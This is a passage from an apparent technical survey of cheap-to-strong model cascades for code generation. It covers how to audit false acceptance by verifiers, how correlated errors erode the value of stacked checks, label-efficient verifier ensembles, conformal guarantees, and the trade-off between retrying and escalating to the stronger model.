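Ten programs from Luna cost about 0.26 cents, or an eighth of a call to Astra. If the strong model were only ten times as expensive as the cheap one, ten programs would cost as much as one call to the strong model, leaving no saving. Checking for agreement also takes time. ExeCRE needed about 26 seconds per problem, mostly to collect the evidence. The system must also be able to generate valid inputs and run the programs safely, which is practical for short functions and contest problems but much harder for a patch that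 changes a database or a web page.

Agreement is therefore most useful when the strong model is expensive, the code is easy to run and the request is complete, so that the cheap model's mistakes are mostly slips that vary between attempts. A judge is more useful when the code is difficult to run. An exploring judge that takes dozens of steps is hard to justify for a small function, and could be worthwhile only where the strong model would spend far longer on the task. Token probabilities are worth recording either way, because they cost nothing and past results will show whether they help.

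## Measuring how often the check is fooled, and adding further checks

A cascade's logs give a biased picture of its check's errors. When the check rejects a program, the strong model also attempts the task, so the operator can compare the two programs and may discover that the rejected one was correct. The cascade doesn't re-examine accepted programs, so its logs don't show which of them are wrong.

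In the earlier 1,000-task example, the check with a = 0.30 accepts 660 programs, of which 120 are wrong. Suppose users notice and report one wrong program in six. From these 20 reports, the operator concludes that 3% of accepted programs are wrong, when the true share is 18%. Users are also more likely to report faults that cause crashes. A function that silently drops the decimals from a price list may go unreported for months. The only reliable remedy is to give a random sample of accepted programs the second look that escalated tasks get automatically.

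### Auditing accepted programs

An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Fix what the estimate will describe: one version of the cheap model, one prompt, one version of the check and one mix of tasks.
2. Draw accepted programs at random, without regard to complaints or to how suspicious they look.
3. Judge each program by a stricter standard than the check, such as a larger test suite or a human reviewer. The reviewer should not see the check's score, and a few rejected programs in the pile keep the reviewer from assuming that everything passed.
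4. Re-examine every program that the stricter standard calls wrong.
5. Report the share of wrong programs with an interval.

The fourth step matters most when the check is good. If 1% of accepted programs are wrong and the reviewer mistakenly marks 2% of the correct ones as wrong, about two thirds of the programs marked as wrong are correct. Human reviewers also need a baseline, which METR obtained by having maintainers judge patches that projects had already merged.

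Suppose the reviewer finds 14 wrong programs among 200, or 7%. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 11%. In the earlier example, the cascade is as accurate as the strong model alone when the false acceptance rate is 13.5%, which means 9.1% of accepted programs are wrong. Because 9.1% lies inside the interval, this audit is too small to show whether the cascade is more or less accurate than the strong model. If an audit four times as large also found 7%, the interval would be about 5.4% to 9.0%, just low enough to conclude that the cascade is more accurate.

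The operator can also send the audited tasks to the strong model. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, 200 short requests cost about $4. A reviewer can run both models' programs on the same inputs and start with the cases where the outputs differ, although programs that agree may share a mistake. The operator can also use the extra calls to measure how often the strong model succeeds on accepted tasks, separately for those where the cheap model's program was right and those where it was wrong. Without these measurements, the accuracy formula relied on the assumption that these rates did not depend on the check's verdict.

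With simple random sampling, the reviewer spends most of their time on programs that passed easily. An operator who has a score for each program can instead audit 20% of the programs that barely passed and 2% of the rest, as long as the final estimate counts each audited program in the first group as five programs and each in the second as fifty.

An audit that runs more test cases can find more faults. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write a missile-launch decision program from a NASA specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and admitted a program only if it passed 200 random test cases. Of the 48 programs that passed, 21 failed at least once when they ran a million cases. One of the 21 failed on about 1% of inputs, and most of the others failed on a few hundred inputs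 in a million. A fault that affects 400 inputs in a million gets past 200 random tests about 92% of the time.

The screen rejected nine of the 30 faulty programs that the agents delivered, five that crashed and four that gave wrong outputs. It accepted the other 21, a false acceptance rate of 70%. A fault on one input in 2,500 may be tolerable in a report generator, but it is less so in these programs, which decide whether to launch an interceptor.

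### From accepted programs to the false acceptance rate

Auditing accepted programs is enough to judge the cascade as it stands. To predict what the same check would do on harder tasks, the operator needs a, the share of all wrong programs that pass, and that means counting the wrong programs among the rejected ones too:

a = wrong accepted / (wrong accepted + wrong rejected)

For example, a check on programs for 1,000 tasks might accept 580, of which 40 are wrong, and reject 420, of which 360 are wrong. It has then accepted 40 of the 400 wrong programs, so a is 10%.

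A more direct method is to collect the cheap model's wrong programs from past tasks with trusted answers, run the check on all of them and count how many it accepts. If it accepts none of 300, the true acceptance rate is probably not zero, but it is unlikely to exceed 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of no acceptances would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 4.9%. In general, if the check accepts none of n wrong programs, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n.

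| Wrong programs tested | Upper limit if none pass | Upper limit if one passes | Upper limit if three pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

These numbers count wrong programs, not tasks. A cheap model with p = 0.6 produces 300 wrong programs in about 750 tasks, but a model that is right 94% of the time needs about 5,000 tasks. Several attempts at the same task are not separate evidence, because they tend to contain the same mistake. The limit also covers only faults that the stricter standard can detect, and what it could detect varied widely among the SWE-bench audits.

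### Whose errors to test

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that the errors used to test a check have to come from the generating model itself, because the dangerous ones are those that this model tends to make and this check tends to miss. Testing on planted bugs or a public dataset can produce a reassuringly low miss rate that has little to do with how the check performs in the cascade. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to catch an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. Farrag's judges showed a similar gap for code, missing far more of the unnoticed faults than of the planted ones.

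For the same reason, the estimate is no longer valid after an update to the cheap model. The wrong programs in the collection no longer represent those the cascade will produce, and a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, as they were on SWE-bench Verified. A new prompt can also change the errors, as can a provider's update to a model without a change of name. The operator can reuse the tasks and the stricter standard, and only has to run the new model on those tasks and label its programs.

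### What an independent check adds

If an audit shows that too many wrong programs pass, the obvious response is to add another check and accept only programs that pass both. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a rule for how passing a check changes the odds that a program is correct, which are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Passing multiplies those odds by b/a, where b is the rate at which the check accepts correct programs and a is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

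With p = 0.6, the odds that an answer is correct start at 1.5. A check with b = 0.9 and a = 0.30 multiplies them by 3, to 4.5, which is the 82% accepted-set accuracy calculated earlier. A second check of the same quality raises the odds to 13.5, or 93%, and a third to 40.5, or 98%. In Aksu's example, a solver that is right 55% of the time reaches 99.9% after five checks with b = 0.8 and a = 0.2. Majority voting would need about 1,400 of the solver's answers to reach the same accuracy.

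The multiplication is valid only if the checks err independently among correct programs and among wrong ones. For example, a wrong program that fooled one check must be no more likely than any other wrong program to fool the next. Aksu also proves that decisions from checks that all use the same evidence can never be better than the best single decision based on that evidence. Running a fixed test suite twice therefore adds nothing. Asking a judge to read the same program five times averages out some of its random errors but adds no new evidence, whereas one test on a new kind of input might.

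### Why later checks catch less

Aksu left open what happens when checks share only some of their errors, and Han's paper supplies a theory for that case. In it, each wrong program has its own acceptance rate α, the chance that a check from a given family passes it. A program with an obvious crash might have α = 0.01, and one with a subtle boundary error α = 0.9. If the checks never reject a correct program, the accuracy of the programs that pass k checks is

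accepted-set accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p)·m_k)

where m_k is the k-th moment of α, meaning the average of α to the power k over the cheap model's wrong programs. If α is the same for every wrong program, m_k is simply a to the power k and the formula reduces to Aksu's rule. If α varies, m_k is larger.

If three quarters of a model's wrong programs have α = 0.1 and the rest have α = 0.9, the average is 0.3. Two checks with independent errors would pass 9% of the wrong programs, but these two pass 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81, or 21%. The programs with α = 0.9 start as a quarter of the wrong programs and make up three quarters of those left after one check. After two checks they make up 96%, and a third check passes 87% of the wrong programs that reach it. Each check removes mostly easy errors, so the remaining programs, which Han calls survivors, are harder to catch than the average α suggests.

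Han's main case has p = 0.5, an average α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong program:

| Checks passed | Accuracy if the checks are independent | Accuracy with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, about 47 in 1,000 accepted programs are wrong, while the calculation that assumes the checks are independent predicts between two and three. The two figures are the same after one check, so an operator who has measured a single check correctly can still underestimate the error rate after five by a factor of about 20.

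Even this moderate correlation can determine whether a second check makes the cascade worthwhile. The table below uses the earlier 1,000-task example, in which the strong model alone solves 770 tasks. It assumes that the two checks reject correct programs independently unless they are identical.

| Checks, each with b = 0.9 and a = 0.30 | Wrong programs accepted | Tasks solved | Calls to the strong model |
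|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 120 | 737 | 340 |
| Two independent checks | 36 | 776 | 478 |
| Two checks, correlation 0.3 on wrong programs | 61 | 764 | 453 |
| The same test suite run twice | 120 | 737 | 340 |

The second check needs to run only on programs that passed the first, so it is cheaper to put the less expensive check first.

### Blind spots and checks that do harm

Some wrong programs may have α = 1, meaning that they pass every check of the same family, however many the operator adds. If these make up a share B of the cheap model's wrong programs, accepted-set accuracy cannot exceed p / (p + (1 − p)·B), where p is the share of the cheap model's programs that are correct. With p = 0.5 and B = 0.1, adding more checks of that family cannot raise it above 91%.

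Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment with published standards suggests that B can be large. Test suites written without the rules kept missing the same 14 of 29 wrong programs. If those 14 were a true blind spot and the cheap model were right on 60% of tasks, the ceiling would be about 76%.

Real checks also reject correct programs, and they reject some more often than others, perhaps because of an unusual style. Han gives an example in which a check accepts 67% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones on average, again with p = 0.5. Accuracy rises from 69.0% after one check to a peak of 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. By twenty checks, the check almost always accepts nearly all the wrong programs that remain, while each further check still removes some correct ones. The calculation that assumes independent checks predicts almost perfect accuracy after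 twenty.

Five checks would already be too many for a cascade in this example. Together they accept only about 18% of the correct programs and 5% of the wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten tasks go to the strong model. The cascade would save money only if the call to the cheap model plus all five checks cost less than about 12% of a call to the strong model.

Han tested the theory on synthetic data. In one simulation of 4,000 wrong answers, a model fitted to eight verdicts per answer predicted 95.4% accuracy after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. But the simulated verdicts followed the theory's assumptions, so the result shows that the estimation method works if the theory is right. The theory has not yet been confirmed on real checks. It also uses one number per program to describe a whole set of checks. This suits repeated calls to one judge better than a mixture of tests, judges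 and scorers.

Measuring the correlation is fairly easy. The operator runs a judge twice on each of the cheap model's known wrong programs and calculates

correlation = (share accepted both times − a²) / (a·(1 − a))

If the judge accepts 30% of the programs on average and accepts 15.3% both times, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.3. The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated one check that always accepted a tenth of the errors and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. Their ceilings were 91% and 100%, respectively. Five verdicts per error were barely enough to tell the two checks apart, but fifty were enough.

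With two different checks, the operator needs no theory and can run both on the same collection of wrong programs and count how many pass both. If the first check accepts 30% of 300 wrong programs and the second accepts 20%, about 18 would pass both if their errors were independent. If 45 pass both, the second check removes only half of the 90 wrong programs that reach it, although it rejects 80% of the full 300.

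### How often models fail together

Several teams have measured the errors that models share. For code, the evidence comes from models writing programs. It is relevant to checks because a cascade may compare programs from different models, or have one model write tests for another's programs.

For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 contest problems from twelve models in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then recorded which of the remaining tests each program failed. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on edge cases 71.8% did. This may be partly because some tests are harder for all the programs, so the team analysed edge cases separately.

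A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have produced, and the share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the model helped most. Rewording the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference, so rephrasing a request to the same model is unlikely to give an operator independent evidence.

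At least two of Ron and colleagues' missile-launch programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Ron and colleagues traced these shared failures to a geometric mistake that many of the programs made. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, these programs computed the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal and in programs from several agents, so changing language or vendor did not remove it.

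Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removes a fault that only one of the three programs has, but the geometric mistake gets through when two of them share it.

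Model judges show the same pattern outside code. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *RouteAudit*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied three checks on school mathematics answers and found that the checks' errors had correlations of 0.57 to 0.88. In three of four setups, one well-chosen check was as good as the full set and used half to two thirds fewer calls. They also trained small models to choose which checks to run on each question, but none of the 480 training runs beat the best fixed choice at the main price they studied.

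The negative result is tentative because the experiment had little statistical power. Even with 1,319 test questions, the procedure would have detected a true gain of three percentage points only 44% of the time. An operator comparing two sets of checks on a few hundred tasks has the same problem and can easily mistake noise for an improvement.

Choosing a different vendor for the second check is sensible but does little to guarantee that its errors will differ from the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Checks that use different evidence are more promising. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines three signals for code: the model's uncertainty about individual tokens, the consistency of its plans in pseudo-code,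 and the program's behaviour on tests the model wrote. It finds that they complement each other.

### Combining many checks with few labels

Requiring a program to pass every check gives accurate and inaccurate checks the same weight. Weighting them by accuracy would be better, but learning the weights normally takes thousands of labelled answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a method that needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, often five to ten.

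Weaver begins with up to 33 trained scorers and model judges. It converts each score to accept or reject, using the few labels to choose the cut-offs, and drops checks that accept or reject almost everything. It then estimates how accurate each remaining check is from how often the checks agree. If two checks err independently, then

share accepted by both = p·b₁·b₂ + (1 − p)·a₁·a₂

The left side needs no labels, and the labelled questions provide an estimate of p. Each pair of checks gives equations of this kind, and Weaver searches for the acceptance rates that best fit all of them. It then combines the checks' verdicts on each answer into a probability that the answer is correct.

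Saad-Falcon and colleagues used this probability to choose among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. These are the average results on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| How the system chose an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked scorers | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Oracle | 91.9% |

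Running dozens of large models on every answer would cost too much for a cascade meant to save money. The Weaver team therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined score. The smaller model kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and cut the computation for checking by more than 99%.

None of the benchmarks involved writing programs, so how well Weaver works on code is unknown. The results measure only ranking, so they do not show whether Weaver's probabilities are accurate enough to set a cascade's threshold.

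The independence assumption is a reason to doubt that they are. Checks that share a blind spot agree on wrong programs, and anyone using the equation above would mistake that agreement for accuracy. Suppose two checks each have b = 0.9 and a = 0.30, their correlation on wrong programs is 0.3, and p is 0.6. Then 54.7% of programs pass both. Fitting that rate under the independence assumption gives b = 0.93 and a = 0.25, which implies that 95% of the programs that pass both are correct, when the true figure is 89%.

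Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found that the independence assumption fails in practice. On answers and scores from the Weaver project, an older method that relies fully on independence did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings. Their own method, which needs no labels, first adjusts the cut-off for each check to make the verdicts look as independent as possible, then uses a weaker form of the assumption to estimate accuracy. It was competitive with Weaver, but it requires most of the checks to be better than chance, and the reported tests again cover science and mathematics.

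Database queries are the closest application to code. *SALUS* (2026) looks for faulty entries in benchmarks that pair questions with database queries in SQL. Several models from different companies write a query for each question, and the system compares the results and structure of these queries with those of the benchmark's own query. It also checks cues in the question, such as whether the query counts something when the question asks "how many". A statistical model weights these signals without human labels. A cascade has no reference query, but it could use the cues and compare the cheap model's query with queries from other inexpensive models.

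### Guarantees from past tasks

An operator who has labelled some past programs can use selective methods to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee that bounds the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The operator lists thresholds from strict to loose before looking at the labels, calculates an upper limit on the error rate at each, stops at the first threshold whose limit exceeds the target, and uses the one before it.

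Suppose the target is at most 5% wrong programs among those accepted, with 95% confidence:

| Threshold | Past programs accepted | Wrong among them | Upper limit on the error rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0 | 3.0% | Continue |
| 0.90 | 200 | 3 | 3.8% | Continue |
| 0.80 | 300 | 12 | 6.4% | Stop and use 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the observed error rate is 4%, but 300 programs are too few to establish that the true rate is below 5%. If even the strictest threshold fails, the method certifies no threshold, and developers should either have the cascade escalate everything or collect more labels.

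"Trust or Escalate", a 2024 paper by Jung, Brahman and Choi, applies this approach to a cascade of language-model judges. Each judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a calibrated threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger judge. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the cascade guaranteed more than 80% agreement with people while deciding almost 80% of the cases. The judges were predicting which answer people preferred, so these figures do not carry over to judging whether a program is correct.

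Conformal methods can bound the false acceptance rate instead. If the operator has scores for 199 of the cheap model's wrong programs and accepts only programs that score above the tenth highest of these, a new wrong program has at most a 10 in 200 (5%) chance of passing. This bound requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold may accept wrong programs somewhat more often.

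Both guarantees require past and future cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their statistical behaviour. This condition fails if the cheap model is replaced, if a team starts sending database migrations to a cascade calibrated on string functions, or if the cascade retries tasks but was calibrated only on first attempts. The guarantees also apply to all tasks together, so they do not protect a group of users whose requests fail unusually often.

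An operator can limit these risks by calibrating separately for each major kind of task and by continuing the random audit after launch. If the audit finds 12 wrong programs in 100 when the certified limit was 5%, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance, and the threshold needs recalibrating.

### What coding products disclose

Companies whose products choose a model automatically have described the selection process in general terms. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that a router picked between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools required and the user's stated wishes. It said the signals used to train the router included measured correctness and how often users switched models. According to its 2025 documentation, the code editor Cursor had an "Auto" setting that chose a model suited to the task and reliable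 under current demand, and could switch models if it detected degraded output.

These descriptions mostly concern choosing a model before it answers. They don't give a false acceptance rate or the accuracy of the code that the cheaper models delivered. GitHub Copilot's automatic setting does show which model produced each response, so a customer can run an audit. A team can draw 200 merged changes at random for each model, judge them all by the same standard and compare how often each model was wrong, though the product may have skewed the comparison by giving the harder tasks to the stronger model.

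## After a failed check: retry, repair or call the stronger model

When a check rejects the cheap model's program, calling the strong model is only one option. The cascade can:

- sample again, sending the cheap model the same prompt in the hope of a different program
- repair, showing the cheap model its program and the failed test
- replan, asking the cheap model to discard the program and try another approach
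- reason longer, switching the same model into a mode where it works through the problem before answering
- escalate to the strong model.

The escalation rule extends to this choice by giving each option its own success rate and price. But retry and repair both produce another program from the cheaper model, which must go through the same check, so the check's errors matter again.

Many studies of these options used the benchmark's grading tests both to detect the failure and to judge the next attempt, so no program that was wrong by the benchmark's standard could pass. These studies measure how often a model can recover from a failure, but they assume that the check never accepts a wrong program. Two calculations show how much a weak check can change the results.

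### When a retry is cheaper than escalation

Retrying is a good choice if the check often rejects correct programs. Suppose the cheap model always solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and never solves the other 200. The check accepts half of the correct programs and a tenth of the wrong ones. (The older judges in Jin and Chen's study also rejected about half of correct programs.) As before, a cheap call costs 1 unit, a strong call costs 10 and the check is free. The strong model solves 95% of the tasks that the cheap model solves and 50% of the others.

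The check rejects 400 correct programs and 180 wrong ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. The cascade can escalate all 580 tasks immediately, or let the cheap model try each one again and escalate only those that fail the check again.

| After the first rejection | Cost of further calls | Tasks solved | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at once | 5,800 | 870 | 20 |
| Retry once, if the check misjudges individual programs | 4,200 | 871 | 38 |
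| Retry once, if the check misjudges whole tasks | 6,200 | 861 | 38 |

In the second row, each new correct program has a 50% chance of passing, and the retry saves 1,600 units with no loss of accuracy. This could happen if a judge rejects code written in a particular style. In the third row, the check rejects every correct program for the same 400 tasks, for example because a generated test expects the wrong output. The retry recovers none of the correct programs and only gives the wrong ones a second chance to pass.

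An operator can often tell these cases apart. If several differently written programs fail the same test with the same output, the test may be wrong. If the same program passes a test on some runs and fails it on others, rerunning the test takes less compute than generating a new program.

### When retries hide failures

Retries have the opposite effect if the check accepts many wrong programs, as the work on resampling found. The next table uses the earlier example with p = 0.6, b = 0.9 and a = 0.30, in which the strong model alone solves 770 of 1,000 tasks. It assumes that the cheap model always solves the same 600 tasks and that each wrong program has an independent 30% chance of passing the check.

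| Cheap attempts before escalation | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Cost of all calls | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 120 | 4,400 | 737 |
| 2 | 594 | 204 | 3,360 | 698 |
| 3 | 599 | 263 | 2,920 | 669 |
| 5 | 600 | 333 | 2,448 | 634 |

Giving the cheap model five attempts instead of one cuts the cost by 44% and raises the share of tasks it appears to handle from 66% to 93%. It also nearly triples the number of wrong programs that pass the check and are delivered. The second attempt recovers 54 correct programs, but almost every program the check accepts on later attempts is wrong.

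A stricter check reduces the number of wrong programs accepted through retries, but doesn't eliminate them. With a = 0.05, five attempts raise the number of accepted wrong programs from 20 to about 90, and the cascade solves 755 tasks instead of 787. If the cheap model repeats the same mistake each time, a fixed test suite gives the same verdict, so the retries do less harm but also don't help.

### More reasoning in the same model

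In *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) compared further quick attempts with longer reasoning. The experiment ran an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single workstation and tested it on the 225 exercises of Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of small programming tasks in six languages. After each failure, the model received the test output and tried again. The baseline allowed ten fast attempts. The other schedules switched the model into reasoning mode after two, three or four fast attempts, and one of them brought in a second model for the last two attempts.

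| Schedule | Exercises solved in each run | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fast attempts | 205 | 2 h 7 min |
| Four fast, four reasoning | 216, 215, 217 | 2 h 17 min to 2 h 44 min |
| Three fast, four reasoning | 219, 221 | 3 h 3 min to 3 h 15 min |
| Two fast, four reasoning | 220, 216 | 3 h 11 min to 3 h 16 min |
| Four fast, two reasoning, two by the second model | 219, 219 | 3 h 26 min to 3 h 39 min |

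In the baseline, fast retries solved few additional exercises after the third attempt. The first four attempts solved 90, 83, 23 and 2 exercises, and the next six solved 7 of the 27 that remained. In the two runs with a second model, two reasoning attempts solved 20 of the 28 remaining exercises in one and 14 of 25 in the other. Other runs, which started a new conversation when they switched to reasoning, solved up to 222 exercises in total.

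The second model brought no clear benefit, because the results of the two runs that used it fell within the range that one model reached alone. This is weak evidence against escalating to a much stronger model. The second model was a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash compressed to about two bits per parameter, and it was used only on exercises that remained unsolved after six attempts. It solved two of eight in one run and five of eleven in the other.

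Identical runs differed on as many as nine exercises, so the differences among the reasoning schedules could easily be noise. The gain over the baseline is more convincing. Hudes ran the baseline only once, but three earlier runs of ten fast attempts, with slightly different settings, solved 201, 202 and 204 exercises. But the schedules' lengths were based on results from these same exercises, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

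The same tests stopped each run and graded it, and the model saw their output between attempts. The 215 to 222 solved exercises therefore show how often the model could eventually satisfy a known, complete test suite. With a weaker suite, some of the late successes would probably have been false acceptances.

In one of the two-model runs, 78 of the 219 minutes went to six exercises that were never solved. A cascade therefore needs a limit on time or attempts.

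### Choosing a different action for each failure

A fixed schedule responds to every failure in the same way. In *CodeRescue*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a router to choose between repairing, replanning and escalating. They had a cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano, attempt about 27,300 problems from five coding benchmarks. When it failed, they ran all three actions and recorded which ones succeeded. Repairing and replanning used GPT-5.4-nano again, and escalation called GPT-5.4.

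The router is a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. It reads the problem, the type of failure and the error output, but not the failed program. During training, the right answer was the cheapest action that had worked. On 360 held-out failures, the results were:

| Policy | Failures solved | Cost per failure, in thousandths of a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 27.5% | 1.24 |
| Always replan | 45.3% | 1.59 |
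| Always escalate | 68.6% | 7.22 |
| Router, medium budget | 71.7% | 2.56 |
| Router, no budget limit | 81.7% | 5.51 |

At the medium budget, the router solved slightly more failures than always escalating, for about a third of the cost. A simpler cascade, choosing only between cheap recovery and escalation, solved 63.6% at a similar cost. General models asked to choose an action did badly. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 45.3%, the same as always replanning, but cost four times as much.

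The router could do better than always escalating because the actions succeeded on different problems. Of 720 held-out failures, 28% could be solved only by a cheap action, 45% only by escalation and 27% by either. He and colleagues had excluded every failure that no action solved.

The excluded cases make up roughly 60% of failures, since about half of all the problems failed at first and about 30% of all the problems stayed unsolved whatever the action. If these cases had been included, always escalating would have solved about 27% of failures and the router at most about 33%. Both would also have spent money on the failures they didn't solve, because neither can choose to stop.

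Two other details make the 81.7% less certain. First, the router's input included the benchmark's name, the problem's difficulty and a label for the type of algorithm, which user requests don't normally include. In a comparison of training recipes, adding these labels raised the solve rate from 65.6% to 69.7%. Second, the same comparison gives 70.0% for what appears to be the final router, on a test set of the same size and description. The paper does not explain why this differs from 81.7%. At 70.0%, the unrestricted router would be barely more accurate than constant escalation.

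The 28% also does not mean that cheap models have abilities that strong ones lack. Some of those problems may be ones that the strong model failed by chance and would have solved on a second attempt. *Scrouting* (Mukunda NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found supporting evidence in public results on three software benchmarks, where the strongest model also solved about 94%, 91% and 77% of the tasks that weaker models solved. These figures are rough estimates of s1, which strongly affects the break-even false acceptance rate.

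*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chains of 20 coding requests. All ten models tended to fail on the same chains, and a stronger model completed more requests but not different ones. Retrying still helped, as the models completed 51% of chains on an average attempt and 71% at least once in eight attempts. A cheap retry is therefore attractive mainly for its price and the chance that another attempt succeeds by luck.

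Whether to repair or replan also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the cheap model, repairing solved 76.0% of failures and replanning solved 65.1%, whereas replanning solved more with GPT-5.4-nano. An operator can compare both methods on a few hundred past failures before training any router.

### Keeping the cost of recovery within a budget

The router from He and colleagues can work to a different budget without retraining. For each failure, it gives every action a score between 0 and 1. As in the rule of Dekoninck and colleagues, the system subtracts λ times the action's cost from this score and chooses the action with the highest result. A larger λ therefore favours cheaper actions.

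To set λ, the operator takes n past failures that played no part in training and calculates the average cost of the chosen actions at each possible λ. The system then uses the smallest λ for which

(n × average cost + highest possible cost) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

The extra term allows for the next failure having the maximum possible cost. With 360 past failures, an average cost of 2.50 and a maximum of 20, the left side is about 2.55, so this λ is acceptable for any budget of at least 2.55.

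The expected cost then stays within the budget, under the same exchangeability condition and limits as the conformal bound on false acceptances, but the guarantee covers only cost. On two of the four difficulty levels in one benchmark, a tighter budget raised the solve rate, because the unrestricted router escalated problems on which the strong model did no better.

The scores are not probabilities of success. A problem that both replanning and escalation can solve counts as a replanning problem in training, so a low score for escalation may only mean that a cheaper action would also work. To use the escalation rule with a price for errors, an operator would have to estimate each action's success rate separately.

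### Escalating before the cheap model finishes

Waiting for a finished program is wasteful when the cheap model is an agent that takes dozens of steps through a large project. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) runs the cheap model for a few turns before deciding whether it should continue. A value head, a small classifier on top of a 7B language model, uses those turns to predict whether the cheap model will solve the issue. If the score is below a threshold, the strong model starts again from the original issue.

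They justify this with a theorem. Let U₁ and U₂ be the values of using the cheap and the strong model on a task, after subtracting their prices, and let Z be the information available to the router. The best average value it can achieve is

V(Z) = E[max(E[U₁ | Z], E[U₂ | Z])]

By the theorem, V is at least as high with the first turns as with the issue text alone. Suppose two kinds of issue are equally common and look identical from the issue text. The cheap model has a value of 0.9 on one kind and 0.1 on the other, and the strong model has a value of 0.7 on both. With the text alone, the cheap model averages 0.5, so the router always chooses the strong model, for a value of 0.7. If the first turns reveal which kind of issue it is, the router can use the cheap model on the first kind and the strong model on the second, which raises the value to 0.8.

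This is true of any extra information if the router uses it perfectly and obtaining it takes no resources. A trained value head meets neither condition exactly, so its benefit has to be measured.

Son and colleagues plotted issues solved against cost for every threshold, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one. They scaled the plot so that the cheap model alone is at (0, 0) and the strong model alone is at (1, 1). Route-AUC is the area under the resulting curve, and a random mixture of the two models scores about 0.5. Route-AUC was 0.627 when the value head was given only the issue, 0.780 after two turns and 0.750 after three.

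The improvement is uncertain because the test covered only 100 issues. The two models' solve rates differed by eight percentage points across the full benchmark, so the plot's full vertical range corresponds to about eight issues if the sample is typical. The value head also got no better at predicting the cheap model's success, with an AUROC of 0.620 before any turns and 0.605 after two. On a different test set, routers with GPT-5-mini as the cheap model did worse when given the turns.

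SWE-Router also leaves out the final check. If the cheap model submits a patch during the first few turns, the system returns it immediately, without running the value head. If the value head predicts success from the early turns, the system lets the cheap model finish and returns its patch untested. A cascade could use the early prediction to abandon attempts that are likely to fail and still test every patch that the cheap model completes.

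Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *R2V Agent*, make the decision at every step, so the strong model can take over for one step and then hand back control. The small model proposes five possible actions, and a simple program scores them. For Python exercises, this program runs a quick test and looks at the structure of the code. A router combines these scores with the model's token probabilities and estimates the risk that the small model will fail the task. It calls the strong model if the risk reaches

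(price of a strong step − price of a cheap step) / penalty for continuing towards a failure

With prices of 50 and 1 and a penalty of 200, the threshold is 0.245. This is Chow's rule again, since it assumes the strong model will succeed. The training labels are based on whether the small model failed when it worked alone, not on whether the strong model would have done better.

| Policy | HumanEval+ solved | Steps by the strong model | TerminalBench solved | Steps by the strong model |
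|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 91.9% | 0% | 81.1% | 0% |
| R2V | 94.3% | 0.6% | 93.3% | 33.9% |
| Fixed rules based on the scores | 97.4% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 66.0% |
| Strong model alone | 98.8% | 100% | 98.1% | 100% |

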